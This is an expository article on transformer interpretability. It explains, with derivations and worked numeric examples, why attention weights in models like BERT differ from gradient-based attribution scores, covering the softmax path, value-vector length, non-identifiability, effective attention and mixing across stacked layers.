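# Why attention weights and gradient attribution disagree inside transformers

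## What attention weights and gradient attribution measure

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns a text into a sequence of vectors and revises them layer by layer. Attention heads do much of this revision. They are small components that let the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions. Each head computes a set of non-negative weights that sum to one, called its attention distribution. These weights are easy to extract and plot, and people have long used them to explain what a model does with its input. Gradient attribution, a more general technique, scores an input by how strongly a chosen output responds to a small change in that input. The two methods can give very different pictures of the same head, mostly because they measure different things.

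Attention weights show how much a head draws on the vector at each position, but not how much its output depends on each input word. In the sentence "The river bank flooded", a head halfway up a model might, at the position of "flooded", put a weight of 0.81 on the position of "bank", 0.11 on its own position and 0.04 on each of the other two. The head then draws mostly on the vector at "bank". But earlier layers have presumably mixed "river" into that vector, since the meaning of "bank" depends on it. The output may therefore depend heavily on "river", even though the head gives the position of "river" a weight of only 0.04.

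### The parts of a transformer layer

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. Most of the early studies used BERT, an encoder model that Google released in 2018. In BERT, the embedding also includes a vector for the token's position and another for which of two text segments it belongs to. The resulting vector at position $i$ is $e_i^0$, and the hidden vector at that position after layer $l$ is $e_i^l$. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden vector has 768 entries.

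Inside a layer, every head multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices. The products are a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. To work out what position $j$ should take from position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $j$ and the key at $i$ and divides it by the square root of the key's dimension $d_h$. A function named softmax then turns these scores into weights, and the head sums the value vectors accordingly:

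$$\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad o_j=\sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,v_i .$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Scores of 0, 0, 3 and 1 for the four words in the example give weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.11. The vector $o_j$ is the head output.

BERT-base runs 12 such heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices and a 64-entry output. The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix $W_O$, and passes it through the remaining components:

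$$z_j=\mathrm{LN}\big(e_j^{l-1}+W_O[o_{1,j};\dots;o_{12,j}]\big),\qquad e_j^{l}=\mathrm{LN}\big(z_j+\mathrm{FFN}(z_j)\big).$$

The two plus signs are residual connections, which add the old vector to each block's output so that a position carries its earlier content forward. LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector's entries to mean zero and unit variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. FFN is the feed-forward block, two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

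Only the attention heads move information between positions. Normalization and the feed-forward block work on one position at a time, but they can amplify or suppress what the heads have brought in. They therefore affect context mixing, the entry of information from other positions into a position's hidden vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes this point against analyses that consider only the attention weights, and notes that most of an encoder's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks.

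BERT is an encoder, so a head at any position can give weight to every other position, before or after it. The language models behind today's chatbots are decoder-only. They predict the next token, so a head can give weight only to its own position and earlier ones. The hidden vector at "river" can therefore include information from the later word "flooded" in BERT but not in a decoder-only model, where only the last position can draw on the entire sentence.

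### Gradients and Jacobians

The derivative of a function says how fast its value changes as one input changes. Take $f(a,b)=a^2b$ at the point $a=1$, $b=3$, where its value is 3. Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises the value by about 0.06, and raising $b$ by the same amount raises it by 0.01. The two derivatives are therefore 6 and 1, and the gradient is the list of both, $(6,1)$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the inputs,

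$$f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta .$$

This holds only for small changes in $a$. If $a$ goes from 1 to 2, the approximation gives 9, but the true value is 12.

A head's output is a vector, and each of its entries has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as the rows of a matrix gives the Jacobian, whose entry in row $r$ and column $s$ is the derivative of output entry $r$ with respect to input entry $s$. For one BERT head and one token embedding, the Jacobian has 64 rows and 768 columns, or 49,152 derivatives, and each token in the sentence has its own Jacobian. If $x$ affects $y$ through $u$, the Jacobian from $x$ to $y$ is the product of the Jacobians of the two steps. If $x$ affects $y$ through several routes, the Jacobian is the sum of the products along each route.

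One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of a single number with respect to all the inputs, so a full Jacobian needs as many passes as the output has entries. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which applies input-to-output Jacobians to decoder-only models, scores every input token in a single pass. It chooses one direction $v$ in the output space and computes only $v^\top J$, the sensitivity of the output along that direction. The scores therefore omit the input's effects on the output in other directions.

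### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, turned the Jacobian into a measure of mixing inside a transformer. Earlier uses of gradient attribution mostly started from the model's final output. Hidden Token Attribution starts from a vector inside the model. Let $y$ be that vector and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be vectors that feed into it, one per token. The contribution of token $i$ to $y$ is

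$$c_i(y)=\frac{\lVert \partial y/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert \partial y/\partial x_k\rVert}.$$

The numerator measures how sensitive $y$ is to token $i$, and the denominator sums this sensitivity over all tokens. Like attention weights, the scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a researcher can compare the two distributions directly. Since the method needs no classification task, Brunner and colleagues could run it on pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning.

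One detail of the formula is less settled than it looks. The derivative of a vector with respect to a vector is a matrix, and a matrix has more than one norm. Brunner and colleagues write an L2 norm, and their appendix on the method (C.1) gives the reason for taking a norm at all: they want the absolute amount of a token's contribution, whatever its sign. If the question were whether a token counts for or against a decision, they add, the dot product of embedding and gradient would be the natural choice. The appendix does not specify how the matrix becomes one number. At least three readings are possible. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input change. A third option is to add up the entries of $y$ first and take the ordinary length of that sum's gradient, which needs only one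 backward pass but lets positive and negative effects cancel. For the small Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the three give 3.16, 2.83 and 2. Dividing by the sum over tokens removes any common factor, so the choice makes no difference when the tokens' Jacobians are all multiples of one matrix. It can change the scores when they are not.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses the Frobenius norm, though for a modified score that first multiplies the derivatives by the entries of the input vector. Modarressi and colleagues made this change because gradient-times-input scores had proved more faithful in earlier comparisons, meaning that they better reflected what the model's computation depends on. The plain gradient measures how steeply $y$ responds to $x_i$, but not how large $x_i$ is. A share of 0.3 in Hidden Token Attribution is therefore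 a share of total sensitivity, which is not quite the same as 30% of the content of $y$. The method is also slow. Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to compute their version for 256 sentences, against five seconds for all the weight-based and norm-based analyses they compared.

Because the formula works for any two connected vectors, it can start from a single head. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, used it that way and separated two quantities, both of which take $y$ to be the output $o_{h,j}^l$ of head $h$ at position $j$ in layer $l$:

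- The previous-layer contribution sets $x_i=e_i^{l-1}$. It measures how the head output depends on the hidden vectors that enter the head.
- The input contribution sets $x_i=e_i^0$. It measures how the same output depends on the token embeddings at the bottom of the model, through every layer in between.

In the first layer, the previous-layer contribution and the input contribution are identical, because the vectors entering the head are the embeddings. In later layers they can differ. For the head at "flooded", the previous-layer contribution of the "river" position might be close to its attention weight of 0.04, while the input contribution of the word "river" is 0.3 (both figures are invented for illustration). Pascual and colleagues found that attention in BERT agrees well with the previous-layer contribution, but agrees less with the input contribution as depth increases.

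Neither quantity explains the model's prediction. A head's output is one of 12 in its layer. The layer multiplies it by $W_O$, adds it to the other heads' outputs and the old hidden vector, and passes the result to the layers above, which may amplify it or leave it unused. Brunner and colleagues cite experiments in which only a few heads had a relevant effect on the final output. A head's output might depend almost entirely on "river" even if the model would give the same answer without that head.

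Standard feature attribution, as described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), starts with a single output number, such as the score a classifier gives to a class, and divides the credit for it among the input features. Changing what is differentiated can turn one kind of attribution question into the other. In *Jacobian Scopes*, if $v$ is the embedding of a candidate next word, the score measures how each input token affects the final hidden vector along the direction of that word. Sarpong and Commey also insist that every attribution method makes assumptions. This applies to Hidden Token Attribution, which assumes that infinitesimal changes around the actual input are the ones that matter.

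### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention maps became popular as explanations because they seem to show which words a model uses. Pascual and colleagues observe that if a classifier flags a comment as hate speech while most of its attention falls on neutral words, people may conclude that it was right by luck or because of a spurious pattern in the data. That conclusion assumes that each position still represents its original token at every layer, as *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) makes explicit. The open dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which argued that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell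 on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace constructed a second distribution that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. Their main models were recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, and they computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed. Attention agreed weakly to moderately with gradients in these models, and clearly more in a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. This difference is consistent with mixing between words as a cause of the disagreement, since a recurrent network combines information from neighbouring words before attention is applied.

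Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They agreed that such alternative distributions are easy to find, but showed that these do worse than the learned ones on a simple diagnostic task, which suggests that the learned weights carry information the alternatives lack. The two sides have since moved somewhat closer, but the dispute isn't settled. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's outputs but still find them useful as part of other explanation methods. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, think the 2019 critique seriously weakened the case for treating raw attention maps as causal explanations, but note that practitioners still use them to debug and analyse models. They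 add that attention in a transformer's deeper layers is hard to trace back to specific input tokens, a problem that doesn't arise with a single attention layer.

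## A single attention head: how its output depends on its own inputs

A change to an input vector affects a head's output in two ways. Suppose a head at the position of "flooded" in "The river bank flooded" gives "bank" a weight of 0.81, and someone slightly changes the vector at "bank". The value vector at "bank" changes, and the head passes 81% of that change on to its output. The key at "bank" also changes, which alters the score for "bank", so the softmax redistributes weight among the four words and the output changes further. An attention map shows only the 0.81, while a gradient also includes the effect of the shift in weights.

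### The derivative of a head's output

Write $e_i$ for the vector that enters the head at position $i$, and $s_{ji}=q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_h}$ for the score that the softmax turns into $\alpha_{ji}$. Raising $s_{ji}$ increases $\alpha_{ji}$ at the rate $\alpha_{ji}(1-\alpha_{ji})$. It lowers every other weight $\alpha_{jm}$ at the rate $\alpha_{jm}\alpha_{ji}$, because the weights must still sum to one. Multiplying these rates by the value vectors and adding up gives

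$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial s_{ji}}=\alpha_{ji}\Big(v_i-\sum_m\alpha_{jm}v_m\Big)=\alpha_{ji}(v_i-o_j).$$

So a higher score pulls the output from its current value towards $v_i$. The score itself depends on $e_i$ through the key $k_i=W_Ke_i$, and its derivative is the row vector $(W_K^\top q_j)^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$. Adding the direct effect through the value vector $v_i=W_Ve_i$ gives the Jacobian for any position other than $j$ itself:

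$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial e_i}=\alpha_{ji}\left[W_V+\frac{(v_i-o_j)(W_K^\top q_j)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right],\qquad i\neq j.$$

The term with $W_V$ is the value path, and the other is the softmax path. The softmax path is a column vector times a row vector, so it depends only on the part of a change in $e_i$ that lies along $W_K^\top q_j$, and it moves the output only along the line from $o_j$ to $v_i$. Both paths are multiplied by $\alpha_{ji}$, so a position with zero weight, such as any later position in a decoder-only model, has no influence.

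When $i=j$, the incoming vector also supplies the query, and a new query changes all the scores at once. The Jacobian then has an additional term:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_m\alpha_{jm}(v_m-o_j)(W_Q^\top k_m)^\top .$$

This term has no overall factor $\alpha_{jj}$, so the head's output at position $j$ can depend strongly on the input vector there even when the head gives that position almost no weight, since that vector determines how the weight is distributed.

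Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) derived this Jacobian in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to find out whether a head's sensitivity has an upper limit. It doesn't, because of the query term. When the vectors have a single entry, this term is proportional to the variance of the inputs under the attention distribution, which can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the inputs are 0, 10 and −10, and all learned weights are 1. At the position whose input is 0, the query is also 0, so the head gives each position a weight of one third and outputs 0. Raising that input to 0.1 gives 10 more weight than −10, and the output rises to about 5.8. At the original inputs, the derivative with respect to the position's own input is 67, compared with one third for each of the other two. Normalized gradients therefore give the position 99% of the contribution, although the attention distribution is even.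 Layer normalization should prevent such extremes in BERT, because it keeps the incoming vectors at a moderate and fairly similar length.

Many analyses avoid these complications by freezing the attention weights, which means treating them as constants when differentiating. Only the value path then remains, and the Jacobian for every position, including $j$, is $\alpha_{ji}W_V$. All the Jacobians are multiples of one matrix, so $\lVert W_V\rVert$ cancels whichever norm one uses:

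$$\frac{\lVert\alpha_{ji}W_V\rVert}{\sum_m\lVert\alpha_{jm}W_V\rVert}=\alpha_{ji}.$$

When the attention weights are held fixed, the previous-layer contribution is the attention distribution. Jain and Wallace also held these weights fixed in their experiments, so plain gradient norms taken at their single attention layer would have matched the attention weights perfectly. The disagreement they measured must therefore come from the encoder beneath that layer, or from their use of dot-product scores instead of norms.

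When the weights vary with the inputs, the match is no longer exact. Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch in BERT to the gradient being a first-order approximation. The formula gives a more specific cause within a single head, the dependence of the weights on the inputs. With fixed weights, the head is a linear function of its inputs, and a first-order approximation of a linear function has no error.

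### A three-token example

A small head makes the arithmetic visible. Let the input be "river bank flooded", with a vector of two entries for each word: (4, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The head has dimension 1. Its value is the first entry of the vector, and its key and query are both the second entry. At the position of "flooded" the query is 1, so the scores are 0, 2 and 1. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the output is

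$$0.090\times4+0.665\times1+0.245\times2\approx1.515.$$

Each value is computed from an input's first entry and each key from its second, so the first entry of each gradient comes from the value path and the second comes from the effect of changes in the attention weights.

| Word | Vector | Attention weight | Gradient of the output | Length of gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (4, 0) | 0.090 | (0.090, 0.224) | 0.241 | 0.16 |
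| bank | (1, 2) | 0.665 | (0.665, −0.342) | 0.748 | 0.50 |
| flooded | (2, 1) | 0.245 | (0.245, −0.447) | 0.510 | 0.34 |

The first entry of each word's gradient equals its attention weight. The second entries make the gradient shares differ from those weights. "River" has a share of 0.16 but an attention weight of 0.09, because its value of 4 is far from the current output, so a little extra weight on it changes the output a lot. Raising its key from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 1.515 to 1.538, close to the increase of 0.022 that the gradient predicts. For "flooded", the key contributes 0.119 to the second entry and the query contributes −0.566, so most of its extra share comes from the query's effect on where the head attends. The three words still rank in the same order under both measures.

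How far the shares drift from the weights depends on how $W_V$ compares with the softmax path. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax path fades. The output nearly equals the dominant value vector, so $v_i-o_j$ is small for that token, and all the other tokens carry a small $\alpha_{ji}$. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, made this precise. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights, the softmax can stretch a small change in the scores by at most a factor of

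$$p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

This factor never exceeds one half. It is about 0.39 for the three-word head, 0.24 for a head whose top weights are 0.81 and 0.11, and 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Their bound for the entire head multiplies this factor by the square of the size of the inputs, so concentrated attention alone doesn't guarantee a weak softmax path. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) examines the limit where all inputs grow without bound. Each position then attends to a single token, and the Jacobian reduces to the attention-weighted value path. The paper describes this limit as an oversimplified model of attention.

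The choice of matrix norm, which Hidden Token Attribution leaves open, also matters. In BERT, $W_V$ can respond to changes in up to 64 independent directions, while the softmax path for a position other than $j$ responds to only one. The Frobenius norm counts all these directions, which favours the value path, but a strong softmax path can dominate the spectral norm.

### Large weights on short value vectors

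A position can have a large attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to the head's output, because the head sums the vectors $\alpha_{ji}v_i$ and $v_i$ may be very short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. Their version of the value vector, $f(x)$, also includes the value bias (a constant vector that BERT adds) and the head's part of the output matrix $W_O$.

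In BERT-base, run on 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the length of $f(x)$ within a head had a standard deviation of 22% of its mean, averaged over all heads. In the most variable head, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Two inputs with equal attention weights in that head could therefore make contributions whose sizes differ by a factor of 13.

The clearest case is the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each text segment. Clark and colleagues had found that it attracts very large weights, but that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suspected that heads put weight there when there is nothing useful to gather. Kobayashi and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain this. The more weight a head gives the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tends to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for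 the classification token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. When they measured weighted vectors, they found that the special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little. Decoder-only models put similarly heavy weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words through shorter value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

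These results describe BERT's internal quantities and don't prove that vector length is the better guide. A translation experiment provides an outside check, because people had already marked which German and English words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and paired each English word with the German word that had either the highest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with weighted vectors, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, a conventional alignment program. Weighted vectors also had a lower error rate when averaged across all layers, 60.4 against 68.5, though both rates are poor.

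A plain gradient norm doesn't show whether a token's value vector is short, because with frozen weights the norm is $\alpha_{ji}\lVert W_V\rVert$, which doesn't depend on $v_i$. If we replace "bank" in the three-token example with a separator whose vector is (0, 2), the key stays the same, so the weights and the frozen gradient shares are still 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. But the separator's value is 0, so the head now adds 0.36, 0 and 0.49, and the token with two thirds of both the attention and the gradient contributes nothing to the sum.

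Multiplying the frozen gradient by the input solves this:

$$(\alpha_{ji}W_V)\,e_i=\alpha_{ji}v_i .$$

The product of this gradient and the input is the weighted value vector itself. This is the single-head case of the change that Modarressi and colleagues made to Hidden Token Attribution. Kobayashi and colleagues observed that a gradient norm, like an attention weight, ignores the magnitude of the input. Their measurements, however, suggest that direction matters more than magnitude. The vectors entering the heads varied in length by only 12% on average, about half as much as the vectors $f(x)$. In every head they sampled, the transformation $f$ stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. A value vector is therefore short mainly because the incoming vector points in a direction that $W_V$ and $W_O$ shrink. The norm of $W_V$ is the same for every token, so it cannot explain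 why some value vectors are shorter than others.

In BERT, gradient times input does not exactly match Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, because differentiating removes the value bias, which is a constant. If the bias cancels most of $W_Ve_i$, the full value vector is short, but gradient times input is still large.

A short value vector doesn't make a token irrelevant either. If the weights are free to vary, gradient times input gives, for $i\neq j$,

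$$\frac{\partial o_j}{\partial e_i}\,e_i=\alpha_{ji}\big[v_i+s_{ji}(v_i-o_j)\big].$$

For the separator in the example, this is about −1.13, not 0. The separator takes weight away from "river" and "flooded", which holds the output down at 0.85. Without it, the softmax would divide all the weight between those two words, and the output would rise to 2.54. Weighted value vectors show what enters the sum under the weights the head actually used, but not how the head's output would change if a token were missing.

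### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues raised a separate objection to interpreting attention weights, which is that a head can produce exactly the same output with different weights. They call the weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they proved that the weights are not identifiable on long inputs.

The proof is about counting dimensions. Put the tokens' value vectors, after multiplication by the head's part of $W_O$, into a matrix $T$ with one row per token. If $a$ is the row of attention weights at one position, the head's contribution there is $aT$. The value vectors have only $d_h$ entries, so the rank of $T$, the number of its rows that are linearly independent, is at most $d_h$. With $n$ tokens and $n>d_h$, some rows are combinations of others. There are then nonzero rows $\tilde a$ for which $\tilde aT=0$, and

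$$(a+\tilde a)T=aT .$$

These rows form the left null space of $T$, which has at least $n-d_h$ dimensions. In BERT, $d_h$ is 64, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 64 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

The new weights must also form a probability distribution. To keep their sum at one, the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. This adds one equation, so suitable directions exist whenever $n-d_h>1$. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them nonnegative. The largest possible step is the one at which the first weight reaches zero. This step may have to be very small when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, but in general there are infinitely many alternative distributions. The head outputs the same vector under each of them, so the model's prediction does not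 change either.

The original three-token head is long enough to show this, with three tokens and dimension 1. Its values are 4, 1 and 2. The direction $(1,2,-3)$ sums to zero and contributes $4+2-6=0$ to the output. Moving the weights along it gives these extremes:

| | river | bank | flooded | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weights | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.515 |
| Furthest one way | 0 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 1.515 |
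| Furthest the other way | 0.172 | 0.828 | 0 | 1.515 |

Anyone who saw only the output could not tell whether the head ignored "river" or ignored "flooded".

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in this argument. A head can produce only some weight matrices, because it computes them from queries and keys, and the score matrix for a complete input has a rank no higher than the dimension of the key vectors. They trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, then used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Each alternative required a score matrix of higher rank than the 64 that the head's keys allow, so the head could not have generated any of them.

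This experiment shows that randomly built alternatives fail, but it doesn't rule out others. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than previously thought but still not always unique. Alternatives are also limited if the keys and values stay fixed and only the query at one position may change. A BERT head then has 64 query entries to adjust and 64 output entries to preserve, so in general no nearby query gives the same output. Whether the model could have computed the alternative weights matters for some purposes, but not for tests like Jain and Wallace's, which replaced the attention weights directly.

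### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cancels out. They split each row of weights into a component inside the left null space of $T$ and a component perpendicular to it, and kept only the perpendicular one:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a),\qquad a^{\perp}T=aT .$$

The vector $a^\perp$ is called effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) explain how to compute it. They use a singular value decomposition of the value matrix to find the directions that the matrix maps to zero, then subtract from each row of attention weights its projection onto those directions. Doing this for all 144 heads of BERT-base is slow. The resulting values can also be negative or greater than 1, so effective attention is not a probability distribution.

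In Wikipedia passages, Brunner and colleagues found that effective and ordinary attention coincide for inputs of up to 64 tokens, as the theory requires, and that their correlation falls as the input gets longer. Ordinary attention peaks on the separator in BERT's middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers, but effective attention has neither peak. In one example passage, the effective weight on both special tokens vanished. The largest effective weight between distant words linked "make" to a "them" 48 positions earlier. The object of "make" is also "them", and both pronouns refer to the same people. Brunner and colleagues warned against concluding much from a single case.

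Sun and Marasović tested the idea more systematically, on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. They sorted attention maps by shape, using a classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained in 2019. One of its categories covers the vertical stripes that appear when most positions attend to a special token. On a question-answering task, 27.9% of ordinary attention maps had such stripes, compared with 5.1% of effective ones. For film-review sentences, the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. The separator and punctuation received less weight in effective attention, as Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but the classification token did not. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that this token also contributed little, though in a pre-trained model without fine-tuning.

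The share of striped maps also fell steeply, from 31.8% to 13.0%, on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs. This is puzzling because many MRPC inputs should be too short for effective attention to differ from raw attention at all. Brunner and colleagues counted an average of 58 tokens per example in its development set. The drop would make more sense if the calculation included the padding that fills inputs up to a common length.

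Effective attention is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. Of all the rows that give the same output, it is the one with the smallest sum of squares. This favours tokens with long value vectors, because they can produce the output with less weight. In the three-token example, effective attention is (0.29, 0.07, 0.14). "River" has the largest effective weight despite having the smallest actual weight, and "bank" has the smallest, though it receives two thirds of the actual attention. The example is extreme because its head has dimension 1, but larger heads also favour tokens with long value vectors. This helps explain why the separator, whose value vectors are short, loses weight.

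Effective attention gives a token zero weight if its value vector is exactly zero, but on a short input the token keeps its full weight if the vector is tiny and independent of the others. Kobayashi and colleagues make this criticism in their comparison. They argue that effective attention shows only whether a weight cancels out, and that it equals ordinary attention on short inputs, whereas the length of the weighted vector reflects the size of the contribution on inputs of any length.

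Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to restore the properties of a probability distribution. Their "efficient attention" removes only those directions that leave both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. In the three-token example the result is (0.04, 0.57, 0.39), which looks much more like ordinary attention. The weights do sum to one, but the accompanying proof that they are never negative does not hold. Take three tokens with values 1, 0 and 2 and attention weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The direction to remove is $(2,-1,-1)$, and doing so leaves

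$$(0.33,\;0.82,\;-0.15).$$

The sum is 1 and the output is still 0.03, but one weight is negative.

### Why non-uniqueness does not separate attention from gradients

Brunner and colleagues use "effective attention" to mean the part of the attention weights that affects the output. The derivative along the value path is $\alpha_{ji}W_V$, which contains the full weight, including the component that effective attention discards. Gradients therefore do not follow effective attention. If they did, they would disagree with ordinary attention on every long input, and non-uniqueness would explain at least some of the gap.

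The discarded component cancels out only for the value vectors that the head currently receives. If the three-token head's weights stay fixed and the value of "river" rises from 4 to 4.1, the output rises by 0.009 with the actual weights, by 0.029 under effective attention, and not at all under the alternative distribution that ignores "river". All three sets of weights gave the same output before the change. A gradient measures the response to such changes, so it distinguishes these sets of weights, and it matches the one that the softmax produced. With frozen weights, the Jacobians determine the attention distribution uniquely at any input length. The part of the gradient that passes through the softmax also scales with the full weight $\alpha_{ji}$.

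Non-uniqueness is still a reason for caution about a different claim, which Naim and Asher put in terms of counterfactuals. Explaining a prediction by its attention weights suggests that different weights would have given a different prediction, which is false when the weights differ only by a null-space component. Gradient attribution measures how the output would change if the inputs changed, and this does not depend on whether other weights could have given the same output.

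Because of Brunner and colleagues' result, Pascual and colleagues limited their BERT experiments to inputs of 6 to 64 tokens, for which the output should determine the attention weights. They still found that attention and the input contribution agree less in deeper layers. Since attention agreed well with each head's dependence on its own inputs, the disagreement must arise mostly in the layers below the head, which compute those inputs.

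## Stacked layers: how repeated mixing separates attention from attribution

The layers below an attention head mix information from several tokens into each hidden vector the head receives. Its attention weights can therefore differ from how much its output depends on each input word, even if the gradient of its output with respect to those hidden vectors matches the weights exactly.

### The chain rule

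Token $i$ can affect a head in layer $l$ only by changing the hidden vectors that enter that layer. The chain rule adds up the effects over every position $k$ that the head reads:

$$\frac{\partial o_j^l}{\partial e_i^0}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial o_j^l}{\partial e_k^{l-1}}\;\frac{\partial e_k^{l-1}}{\partial e_i^0}.$$

The factor $\partial o_j^l/\partial e_k^{l-1}$ is the single-head Jacobian from the previous section, and it determines the previous-layer contribution. The factor $\partial e_k^{l-1}/\partial e_i^0$ describes how hidden vector $k$ depends on the embedding of token $i$. The head's attention weights contain no information about this dependence. In layer 1, this second factor is the identity matrix when $k=i$ and zero otherwise, so the two contributions are equal.

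Two simplifications make the effect easy to calculate. First freeze the head's attention weights, so that its Jacobian at position $k$ is $\alpha_{jk}W_V$. Then suppose that every hidden vector depends on every token through the same matrix $B$, multiplied by a non-negative number $M_{ki}$, and that these numbers sum to one over the tokens. The chain rule becomes

$$\frac{\partial o_j^l}{\partial e_i^0}=\Big(\sum_k\alpha_{jk}M_{ki}\Big)W_VB .$$

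The matrix $W_VB$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when Hidden Token Attribution normalizes the scores. If $\alpha$ is the head's row of attention weights and $c$ is its row of input contributions, then

$$c=\alpha M .$$

Row $k$ of the mixing matrix $M$ gives each input token's share in hidden vector $k$. This scalar model replaces each Jacobian with one number. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) turned the model into a method called attention rollout, which estimates $M$ from the attention weights of the lower layers.

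### An example with three tokens

Let the input be three tokens, A, B and C, and let each layer below the head mix them according to

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.10&0.10\\0.25&0.65&0.10\\0.25&0.15&0.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every vector keeps most of its own token, but the vectors at B and C also take a quarter of their content from A. A head above this layer gives the three positions weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. With one mixing layer, $M=P$ and the input contribution of A is

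$$0.05\times0.80+0.05\times0.25+0.90\times0.25\approx0.278 .$$

With two such layers $M=P^2$, and so on. The head's attention weights stay the same in every row of this table:

| Mixing layers below the head | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| 11 | 0.555 | 0.245 | 0.200 |

After two layers, input A contributes the most to the head's output, although the head puts 90% of its attention weight on position C. Input C is still the largest contributor to the hidden vector at its own position, with a share of 0.400 against 0.388 for A. But A also makes up 0.69 of the vector at position A and 0.39 of the vector at position B, and the small weights on those two positions are enough to put A ahead.

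Something similar happens in BERT. Pascual and colleagues found that heads attending mostly to the separator and classification tokens had input contributions spread over the sentence. They concluded that BERT stores general context in the separator's hidden vector and that these heads retrieve it from there. This is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator adds little to a head's output. Hidden Token Attribution scores sum to one no matter how little information the head takes in, so a broad input contribution doesn't show that the head gathers much context.

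### From no mixing to complete mixing

If the mixing matrix is the identity, every hidden vector still depends only on its own token, so attention and input contribution are equal ($c=\alpha$).

If every row of $M$ equals $m$, every hidden vector mixes the inputs in the same proportions. The attention weights sum to one, so $\alpha M=m$ for any $\alpha$. Two heads that attend to opposite ends of a sentence then have the same input contribution.

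The Dobrushin coefficient places a mixing matrix between these extremes. It is the largest distance between any two rows:

$$\kappa(M)=\max_{p,q}D(M_p,M_q),\qquad D(x,y)=\tfrac12\sum_i|x_i-y_i| .$$

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 for the identity matrix. If two heads have attention rows $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their input contributions satisfy

$$D(\alpha M,\beta M)\le\kappa(M)\,D(\alpha,\beta).$$

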